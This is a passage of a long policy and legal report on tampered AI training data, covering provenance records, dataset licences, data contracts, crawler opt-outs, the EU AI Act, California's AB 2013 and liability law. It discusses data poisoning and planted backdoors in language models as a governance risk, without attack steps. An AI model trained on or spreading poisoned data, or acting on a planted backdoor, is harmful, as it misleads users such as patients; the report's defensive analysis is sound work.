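Outsiders can't search a closed corpus for altered pages. They can look for the pages in Common Crawl, but finding them there shows only that the developer could have used them. It may not have collected them, or its filters may have removed them. Outsiders can also use statistical tests to try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text, but *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that in most settings these tests barely did better than guessing.

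The developer can build the same kind of index for itself, so the obstacle is access rather than technology. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that developers above a certain size disclose their pretraining datasets to an outside evaluator. The evaluator could search for the altered pages without publishing the corpus, which would protect trade secrets better than full openness. But the evaluator would still have to trust that the developer had handed over everything, and the paper notes that data is much easier to hide than computing hardware.

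### What security agencies ask for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published nonbinding guidance called *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers the attacks on web-scale datasets that Carlini and colleagues described, and treats the supply of data as one of three main risks, alongside deliberate poisoning and gradual changes in the data a system receives.

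It asks dataset suppliers to attach a hash to all the raw data they refer to, so that users can detect a swapped image, and to sign the new version whenever they revise trusted data. Companies that supply a finished model should be able to give assurances about its training data and certify that none of that data was known to be compromised.

Users of data should choose reliable sources, check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before ingesting it, and verify hashes when they store or move it. They should also keep a signed record of where the data came from and how it changed, with entries that can be added but not rewritten. The agencies advise them to consider requiring a formal certificate from their suppliers.

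Much of this is the recall system described above, and a developer could adopt it without new technology. The certificate is the weakest part, because a supplier that has never checked its data can honestly certify that it contains nothing "known" to be compromised. People also disagree about what a certificate should cover. Sackley points out in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that the UK has no standard for a trusted training dataset and no single public body in charge of the problem. A useful certificate would at least list the checks the supplier ran and their results.

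### How a record changes responsibility

A provenance record affects responsibility by changing what people know or could easily have found out. Once the recall notice goes out, the developer of model 2 can't say it didn't know the model was trained on altered pages. If the developer tells a hospital that uses the model, the hospital can't claim ignorance either. The maintainer of dataset B can't use ignorance as an excuse even before the notice, because it had the signed manifest in May and could have checked it.

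The provenance record doesn't give any of them more control. The nonprofit still can't reach copies on other people's computers, and the hospital still can't correct the model. But the hospital can now be blamed if it ignores what the record shows.

This gives companies a reason not to keep records. Cesarano and Monperrus mention that disclosing a model's history may expose a company to more liability, and the developer of model 5, who recorded nothing, may look more innocent than the developer of model 2. But under Thompson's rule, ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and a company that can afford to train a model can afford to save a list of hashes. A company that chose not to keep a record shouldn't be able to plead ignorance, just as those who can read a good record can't.

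## How licences affect integrity and who bears the loss

If a developer traces a tampered page to a public dataset and wants the maintainer to pay for retraining, it would first check the dataset's licence, in which the maintainer permits others to copy and use the data. In most open licences, the maintainer also refuses to promise that the data is accurate or free of defects. A developer that trains on free data therefore usually bears the loss itself, unless its own terms let it pass the loss on to customers.

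### What the standard terms leave a developer

AboutCode's *Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 International Public License* reproduces the text of CC BY 4.0, one of the most common open licences. The licensor offers the material "as-is" and gives no warranty that it is free of errors or hidden defects, "whether or not known or discoverable". As far as the law allows, the licensor also excludes liability on any legal theory, including negligence. A developer with a tampered copy has no claim under the licence, even if the maintainer carelessly let an intruder change the files.

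The Open Data Commons attribution licence (ODC-By) has a similar disclaimer, with a fallback for where the law doesn't let the licensor exclude liability. The licensor then owes only "actual and direct financial loss" caused by its "proved negligence". In the invented hospital case, the developer lost $5 million on retraining and $2 million on compensation. If the fallback applied, the developer could try to recover the retraining cost as a direct loss, but a court might well call the compensation indirect. The developer would also have to prove that the maintainer was careless, which would be hard if the tamperer had altered the pages before anyone crawled them.

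Common Crawl's terms also require users to "indemnify, defend and hold harmless" the organisation, which means covering its losses and reasonable legal fees. Clauses like this usually apply to claims that arise from what the user did with the data. The clause does not protect a developer that receives tampered pages, and the developer could have to pay Common Crawl's legal fees as well as its own.

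Many dataset maintainers add their own statement about responsibility. *RedPajama* (2024), which describes a large text dataset under ODC-By, makes any consequences of using the data the user's "sole responsibility". *OBELICS* (2023), which describes a dataset of web pages with their images, uses almost the same wording. Both statements give copyright infringement, privacy violations and misuse of sensitive information as examples. Neither mentions tampering, although "any consequences" is broad enough to include it. OpenWebSearch.eu's *Open Web Index Licence (OWIL)* likewise puts the use of its web index at the user's "sole risk", except for liability that can't legally be excluded.

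A disclaimer can bind the people who accept it, but the injured patient never accepted any of these terms. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) similarly says that the licence clauses some model makers wrote to shift copyright liability to users are unlikely to change that liability much. The developer can still try to pass its losses on to the hospital. Newman and Sawicki point out in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) that companies offering AI tools can settle or avoid many legal questions through their own online terms. A large hospital may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small clinic probably can't.

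Open licences also make recalls harder. Under both CC BY and ODC-By, a maintainer can stop distributing a dataset, but people who already have a copy keep their right to use it. A maintainer who withdraws a tampered release can ask them to delete their copies, as LAION did with its illegal images, but can't use the licence to require them to.

### Whether maintainers could promise more

In version 1.0 of the Creative Commons licences, the licensor guaranteed having cleared the rights to the work. Creative Commons dropped that guarantee in version 2.0 and considered restoring it for version 4.0. Its *4.0/Disclaimer of warranties and related issues* records the arguments. Licensors often can't find out about every right in a work, and some licensors can't be located or have no money to pay a claim. A warranty could therefore make users feel safer than they are.

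Lucie Guibault, a copyright scholar, objected that the disclaimer puts the whole burden on the user, even when the licensor knows more, and suggested that the two share the burden. Creative Commons decided against a warranty and added advice to licensors at the top of the licence.

That debate was about rights, and the objections are weaker for a narrow promise about integrity. A maintainer can know whether the files on its download page are the ones it finalised, even if it can't know whether every web page was genuine before the crawl. It could promise that the files match the hashes it published on a given date. CC BY allows this, because its disclaimer applies unless the licensor separately promises otherwise.

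A volunteer with no money couldn't compensate anyone for breaking the promise, but a developer would at least know which check someone had done, and when.

### The collection and the items inside it

The licence on a dataset often covers only the collection. In an example given in ODC-By, the licence covers a database of images, but each image keeps its own copyright and perhaps its own licence. OBELICS has a CC BY licence, but its makers warn that this doesn't replace the licences of the web pages it contains. Open Data Commons offers a separate licence for a database's contents, but both of its licences come "as is", so a developer that receives both has permission to use the database and its contents without any promise that the data is accurate.

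Dataset maintainers tend to refer users to the terms of the sources they drew on. Li and colleagues urge users to check that their use complies with Common Crawl's terms, which allow access mainly for innovation, education and research. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says users must also respect the terms of the sites it crawled. The makers of Proof-Pile-2 left the licences of the underlying datasets unchanged and asked users to follow them. The scientific papers that reached Olmo 3 through RedPajama and Proof-Pile-2 passed through two collections whose makers left users to check that they were complying with the terms.

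CC BY directly helps with integrity in one way, by requiring anyone who shares a modified version to state that they changed it and to keep any record of earlier changes. A tamperer will ignore this requirement, but honest maintainers who follow it leave a partial history of the data.

### How copyright caution weakens integrity

If the images in a dataset can be copied freely, the maintainer can easily keep the dataset intact by storing them and giving everyone the same files. But maintainers don't have permission to redistribute most web images. According to Carlini and colleagues, that is one reason so many image datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents can change.

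Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied this arrangement in CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. They argue that a maintainer who publishes only addresses avoids hosting the pictures and so avoids a copyright claim over them. Users who download the pictures become responsible for following each website's terms, though some may not realise this or may assume that the maintainer has already dealt with permission.

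The researchers tried to download two samples of the list, and only about 77% of the images were still available. They then examined the 50 domains that supplied the most images with English captions. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

They also found that the list leaves out the page where each picture appeared. For nearly half of the images from the 50 domains, the image address belonged to a hosting or content delivery company, so the researchers couldn't find the terms of the website that had used the picture. The omission also makes tampering harder to investigate, because a developer with a suspicious picture can't compare it with the article it illustrated or ask the article's publisher about it.

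Concern about copyright is a good reason for a maintainer not to store images for others, but not for leaving out their cryptographic hashes. A hash contains no usable part of the image, so publishing one doesn't redistribute anybody's work. But because copyright discourages maintainers from storing the images, a developer with an index dataset can only discard an image that fails its check, whereas one with a snapshot can download the original again.

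Some website owners also change their minds after a crawl. Of the images from sites whose robots.txt file mentioned Common Crawl's crawler, 89% came from sites that now ban it completely. Yet people who download CommonPool still send requests to those sites under other names, which gives an annoyed owner a motive and an opportunity to serve them junk data.

### What openly licensed corpora solve

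Some maintainers avoid the problem by collecting only text they may redistribute. In June 2025, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and its partners released the Common Pile, which has about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Common Corpus, led by the French company Pleias, has about two trillion tokens. Maintainers can distribute both as fixed files with published hashes, so a developer who finds a damaged copy can replace it.

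These corpora are smaller than those used to train leading models, but large enough to be useful. The largest Olmo 3 model was trained on more than twice as many tokens as Common Corpus contains. The Common Pile's makers trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, and these performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained with a similar amount of computing power.

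Even careful selection can't guarantee that a licence is genuine, because someone may have put an open licence on work they didn't own. *Public Domain 12M* reports conservative filtering but still advises organisations to verify the status of the images independently.

An open licence also doesn't indicate whether a text is true. Every contributor to Wikipedia agrees to the same licence, so it covers a vandal's false drug dose as well as the correct one. Many public-domain books date from 1930 or earlier, before doctors could prescribe penicillin. A perfect scan of a 1920s medical textbook is intact, authentic and lawful to copy, but following its advice could kill someone.

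Choosing openly licensed sources may increase the risk of someone planting false text in the training data, because many of the best ones are wikis, public code repositories and forums, where strangers can contribute. Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of Dolma 3 but probably a larger share of a smaller, openly licensed corpus, so a well-timed false edit would affect more of the text.

### How reliable licence records are

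Developers can follow a licence only if someone has recorded it correctly. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections, using a process that people with legal training helped design. Annotators gathered every licence they could find for each dataset, looked for one that its creators had clearly applied to the data and not just to the accompanying code, and sorted the licences by what they allow.

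More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences the team analysed were listed under the wrong category of permitted use, often one more permissive than the authors intended. By searching papers and project pages, the team found many of the missing licences and reduced the unspecified share to 30%.

These datasets were for fine-tuning, the later training of an existing model, so the percentages don't carry over directly to pretraining corpora. But people repeatedly repackage and relabel both kinds of data, and they can lose the licence each time. If they can lose something as short as a licence's name, a developer shouldn't assume that they have kept a full history of changes.

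### Websites that no longer want to be copied

The Data Provenance Initiative followed its first audit in 2024 with a study of the websites behind three large text corpora. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes it as an audit of 14,000 sites. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for consent and payment on the web, summarises the main results. In April 2023, almost no site had a robots.txt rule against AI crawlers. A year later, such rules covered more than 5% of the tokens in the corpora and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, one of the three corpora, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

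Later counts measure websites instead of tokens, so they can't be used to extend the same trend. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites completely blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). In 2026, Press Gazette reported that Common Crawl's public opt-out registry included the BBC, Reuters and *The Washington Post*, and that a single entry from a trade association covered more than 900 news websites.

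These restrictions could make corpora less trustworthy as well as smaller. An actively maintained site has someone who might notice a break-in and correct the page. If the owners of such sites opt out first, developers who respect their wishes will depend more on neglected sites, old copies, or people who want to be crawled, such as propagandists.

### What paid contracts cover

A developer that buys data can ask the seller for three main kinds of promise that don't come with free data. A warranty is a promise that something is true, such as that the seller owns the articles it is selling. An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss. An audit right lets the buyer inspect the seller's records or systems.

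Few of the large data contracts are public in full. Companies and journalists have mostly disclosed the price, length and permitted uses. For example, Reddit stated in its 2024 share-offering documents that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Such a contract lets the buyer use people's posts, presumably including the invented stories on r/poisonai, but it doesn't make the posts more accurate.

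The best-known indemnities concern copyright. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others have promised to defend business customers sued for infringement over a model's output. These promises don't help a hospital whose chatbot gives a wrong dose. No well-known data deal is publicly reported to include a warranty against tampering, but this is weak evidence about the contracts themselves, because a careful buyer could have negotiated one in private.

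The wording of a licence can affect who bears a loss. Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to a developer for $2 million a year. Before delivery, an intruder changes 250 articles without anyone noticing. The developer trains on them, later discovers the changes and spends $5 million on retraining.

| What the newspaper promised | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| It owns the rights to its articles | Nothing, because it does own them |
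| It will cover any copyright claims | Nothing, because nobody has made one |
| The files match the hashes it supplied at delivery | Nothing, because the intruder had already changed the articles |
| The articles read as its editors approved them, with liability capped at one year's fee | $2 million, leaving the developer to bear $3 million |
| It will report any break-in within three days of discovering it | No money, but perhaps a warning in time to avoid the retraining |

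Only the promise about editors' approval entitles the buyer to compensation for this kind of tampering, because it compares the archive with the right version, the one the editors approved. The newspaper is also well placed to keep this promise, since it can check the archive against its backups and printed editions. Most contracts between companies cap liability, and a seller who earns $2 million would be unwise to accept unlimited liability for a model that costs far more.

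Penningtons Manches Cooper recommends several of these protections to organisations that buy AI systems, including audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit division of liability. This advice doesn't show what sellers have agreed to.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can't confirm a developer's account of its suppliers by querying the model, and that false statements may come to light only when someone such as a data vendor complains. Arbitration can keep even these complaints private. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) require arbitration for disputes with the people who supply data to its platform.

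### Whether lawsuits encourage better records

*Bartz v. Anthropic* gave developers a financial reason to care where their books come from. Three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that training on books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend fair use to the pirated library. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

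A purchased book is much better for integrity than a pirated one. The buyer knows the publisher and edition, can hash the scan, and can buy a second copy to check a doubtful page. A developer that uses a pirated file doesn't know who handled it or whether they changed it. Anthropic's liability in the case depended on how it had acquired the books, so developers also have a legal reason to keep purchase records.

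But records can also help authors who sue a developer. They have to show that the developer copied their work, and its own files are often the best evidence. Mahari and colleagues named copyright scrutiny in 2023 as one reason developers were disclosing less about their data. Most large lawsuits have targeted AI companies, not the nonprofits that supplied their data. In 2024, Law360 reported that many complaints mentioned Common Crawl and LAION without naming them as defendants. A developer that discloses its source may therefore increase its own risk of being sued, even if the source isn't sued.

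The ruling on fair use removes another incentive to record where data came from. Anyone who shares material under CC BY must credit the creator and keep a link to the source where practical, which produces a basic provenance record. Those conditions don't apply where the law allows the use without a licence. If other courts agree that training is fair use, developers will have less need to track credits.

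Destroying pirated files also makes the integrity of training data harder to check. If a developer trained a model on such files, destroyed them, and later learned that someone had poisoned a few, it could no longer search them. If it had kept the hashes and a list of titles, it could at least match a warning to its training data.

The case should push developers towards traceable purchases of books, because they can buy books and prove it. They have no receipts for billions of web pages, so the commercially safer course there may be to keep good records but not share them. Those records would still help a developer investigate tampering, but they wouldn't help the hospital or anyone else outside the company.

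### What opt-outs and payment add

A robots.txt file normally creates no contract between a website owner and a crawler's operator. *terms.txt* calls it a preference signal that people expect to function as a licensing system. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites one study that found only moderate compliance by AI crawlers, and another that found the major ones generally follow robots.txt rules. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to reach sites that had blocked it, which Perplexity disputed.

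Owners have a growing reason to want money instead. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one, although Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

Two schemes now let owners ask for payment. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group including Reddit and Yahoo launched in September 2025, lets an owner link a robots.txt file to machine-readable licence terms. The terms can require credit, a subscription or a fee. Under Cloudflare's pay per crawl, announced in July 2025, a crawler that requests a page is shown a price and must agree to pay before it receives the content. Cloudflare collects the money for the owner.

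Accepting such terms gives a crawler operator a relationship with the owner that ordinary scraping does not. A payment record can show who supplied a page and when, which would help a developer trace a tampered copy or warn an owner about a break-in. If the record also included a hash of the page, both sides could later agree on what the owner had delivered.

An owner who charges for an article also has a weaker moral case for serving junk in its place. But RSL and pay per crawl deal mainly with permission and price, and paying a fee doesn't by itself get the buyer a promise that nobody has altered the page.

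Payment can even attract suppliers of malicious or low-quality data. Someone who buys an expired domain can set a price for its pages, and a content farm paid for each crawl has a reason to produce more pages. Developers that pay by the page would have to check what they are buying, or they may pay for poisoned data.

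## What the law requires, and of whom

Developers have three kinds of legal duty relevant to tampered training data: to publish information about what they trained on, to protect some systems against attack, and to compensate people their products injure. Few of these rules mention tampering, and the AI Act article that names data poisoning won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What developers in the EU must publish

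The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train the model (Article 53(1)(d)). A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, and its provider is usually the developer that trained it. The requirement also applies to developers who give their models away under open-source licences.

Developers all have to use one template. According to the European Commission, which wrote it, they must give general facts about the model, a list of data sources and some details of how they processed the data. For scraped pages, they name their crawlers, say when they collected the pages and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The questions about processing cover copyright and the removal of illegal content. The template has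 no question about how developers check for tampering, because its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while older models have until 2 August 2027. For the first year, nobody could be fined for ignoring it, and the large developers seem to have been slow to publish summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller projects and companies, including Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative. They also assessed a Microsoft document that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary.

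The researchers graded each document for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss summary got an A and an A+. Microsoft's got a D and an F, partly because the company answered a question about training on public data by saying that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

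That search took place before enforcement began, so it doesn't show what the large developers do now that they risk a fine. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

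Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their safety and security duties. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

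The office may not have enough people to follow all of this up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. People outside the office can help, however. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. An employee who knew that a developer had concealed its discovery of poisoned data could use the whistleblower channel if the silence broke the Act.

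### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, and whether and why it cleaned them. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but has no general exemption for small companies or open models.

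Tampering is not one of the 12 topics. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the law focuses narrowly on the sources and technical characteristics of the data.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted summaries. Shen and colleagues found that Anthropic's was the most detailed and that the other two were brief and vague. Google's summary covers all its generative AI services at once and says that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues thought none of the summaries was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

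xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give away trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. As quoted by Reason (2026), the court treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use or rely on a model. The trade-secret argument failed at this stage because xAI hadn't identified particular secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

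xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in effect in the meantime. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for now, so even a decision for California wouldn't settle whether it is constitutional.

A broad win for xAI could affect other laws too, because LawAI says xAI's arguments would call into question many other proposed disclosure rules for AI. A future law that required developers to publish their checks for tampering would probably face the same objections, although it would be easier to defend as a product safety measure.

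### Would any of this reveal tampering?

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between what data transparency laws are meant to achieve and what they do achieve. They don't include addressing tampering among the purposes they consider, but all three gaps apply to it too.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's goal and the information needed to reach it. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used their personal data needs to be able to ask about specific items and get a yes or no, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. No current law requires it. A website owner whose site has been hacked needs much the same access.

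Suppose an intruder altered five pages of a medical website between 10 and 20 April. The owner reads a developer's EU summary, sees the site among the listed domains and learns that the crawl ran from January to June. The developer may have the altered pages, and the owner can warn it. If the crawl had ended in March, the owner could rule that crawl out. But a small site may not be in the top 10% of domains and so may not be listed, and the owner couldn't tell from a Californian summary that mentions only "publicly available data" whether the developer had crawled the site.

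The summaries can therefore help someone who already knows about tampering decide whom to warn, but they can't help anyone discover it, because they contain no training text, hashes or results of checks.

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act comes closer to addressing data integrity. It requires developers to keep technical documentation, which the public doesn't see, and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must describe where the data came from, how the developer cleaned it and what measures it took to detect unsuitable sources. The Act doesn't mention tampered websites, though it would be sensible to cover them there. Developers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless their model is among the most capable.

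There is a gap between what AB 2013 requires of companies and what anyone can make them do. The law doesn't name an enforcement agency. California's attorney general can probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do this work. A private person who sued would have to show that the missing disclosure itself caused them a financial loss, and could win only an order to comply or the return of money.

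Checking whether a summary is true is even harder. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to food labeling in the US, where 48% of products randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. The agency can test the food, but a model's answers seldom show what data it was trained on. The risk of copyright suits also gives developers a reason to disclose little about their data.

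The impact gap arises when accurate information doesn't change behaviour. If every large developer trains on most of the web, customers who dislike the practice cannot switch to one that doesn't. Companies can also disclose too much. After the US required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly add "may contain manipulated content" to every summary, but this warning would not help a hospital, even though it would be true.

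### Who has to guard against poisoned data

Security rules deal with tampering more directly. The main ones in the EU put duties on different companies.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it says about tampered training data | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Names data poisoning | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | That provider and its suppliers | Nothing specific | With the other high-risk rules |
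| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of one of the most capable models | Nothing specific | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Lists checks for tampering among its protections against insiders | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of software or connected devices | Mentions data poisoning in its introductory recitals | Mostly from December 2027 |

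Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change how they work. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on pretrained components ("model poisoning"). High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, as well as many medical devices.

The duty falls on whoever puts the finished system on the market. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model has to deal with the risk that someone poisoned that model, even if the company has never seen the pretraining data. The words "where appropriate" are open to dispute, since there is no reliable way to find every backdoor.

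In 2026 the EU postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A developer that ignores poisoning in a high-risk system before the applicable date doesn't break Article 15, though it may break other laws.

Article 25 is meant to help the provider, the company that built the hiring tool. Its suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The provider could ask, for example, for a record of the data checks a supplier ran. Suppliers who release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The maintainer of an openly licensed corpus would therefore probably have no obligations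 under this article, but a developer that supplied a general-purpose model trained on it would have to sign. The Act only encourages open-source suppliers to provide documentation such as datasheets.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The article clearly applies if an intruder changes files on the developer's own servers. Developers might also have to consider attacks made by editing public web pages, without touching those servers, if such an attack could plant a backdoor with large-scale effects, but the article doesn't mention this case.

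The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is mostly about assessing and reducing systemic risks, and its security measures focus on preventing model theft. One of those measures, listed among protections against insiders, is to check training data for signs of tampering. Such a check might also catch tampering by outsiders, but signatories could reasonably read the measure as limited to insiders. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that xAI signed only this chapter and not the one on transparency.

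The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It probably covers a model that a company sells as a file for customers to run on their own computers. It generally doesn't cover a purely online service, a medical device, or open-source software supplied outside a business. Manufacturers must protect the integrity of the data their product handles and take care when they add third-party components. But the Act defines a component as software or hardware, so a training corpus doesn't count as one.

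Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The use of a planted backdoor could arguably trigger that duty. A false claim that a model repeats to everyone looks more like a quality problem, and a manufacturer might well decide it had nothing to report.

### When a defective product injures someone

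The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) could help an injured patient more than any of the rules above, although it doesn't mention poisoned data. It requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove how the defect got there, so a patient could win without knowing that anyone had poisoned the training data.

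Two further rules make that proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The delay to Article 15 weakens some claims for compensation because a patient can't rely on a breach of it until it applies.

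Article 13 is the most important rule for tampering. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The directive's recitals give the example of someone exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. A developer therefore can't pay an injured patient less because an unknown attacker contributed to the harm.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. A developer might successfully use this defence against a claim over a well-hidden backdoor, since researchers can't yet find all of those. The defence would be harder to use for a false statement that anyone could find by asking the right question.

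Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so the maker of a dataset could be liable if a dataset counts as a component. The directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into a product or connected to it, which sounds broad enough to include a dataset. One of its examples is the live traffic data in a navigation system. But a finished model doesn't contain its training corpus in the way that a navigation system contains traffic data, and according to the recitals, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice would have to settle whether a dataset qualifies.

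The answer wouldn't matter for most free datasets, because the directive applies only to things supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It expressly excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside one. A volunteer who maintains a corpus wouldn't be liable under it either way. If a company builds a volunteer's free software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the result. The answer matters more for a business that sells cleaned training data.

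All 27 member states must write the directive into their own legislation by 9 December 2026, with some choice over the rules. Finland and Luxembourg, for instance, never allowed the defence about undiscoverable defects under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. The patient would have to use the old national law, which judges should read in line with the new directive where the old law's wording allows, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

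In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which someone was careless. It would have let courts presume that a developer's or user's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law still governs claims based on carelessness, including those against hospitals.

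### Negligence in the US and the UK

In both countries, someone suing for negligence must normally prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on what was foreseeable and which precautions the defendant took.

A developer would probably start by blaming the tamperer. But American courts often follow the *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under the Restatement, a third person's crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Researchers have warned about poisoned web data since 2023, so a developer would find it hard to call the risk unforeseeable.

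English and Scottish courts are more reluctant to hold people responsible for what strangers do. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a fire that intruders started in an empty cinema damaged the buildings next door. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner wasn't liable, partly because it hadn't known about earlier attempts to start fires there. A website owner or dataset maintainer with no warning of a break-in could make the same argument, but the argument would be much weaker after someone had reported the altered pages.

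A developer can rarely recover its own purely financial losses under negligence law in either country. An exception in the UK comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which an advertising agency lost money by relying on a bank's careless credit reference. The judges said that a careless statement could create liability, but the bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The disclaimer in a typical dataset licence would probably protect a maintainer in much the same way.

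The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes product liability without proof of fault, but it follows the old EU directive and doesn't clearly cover software. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms. The statement would guide courts but not bind them.

### The hospital case in the EU

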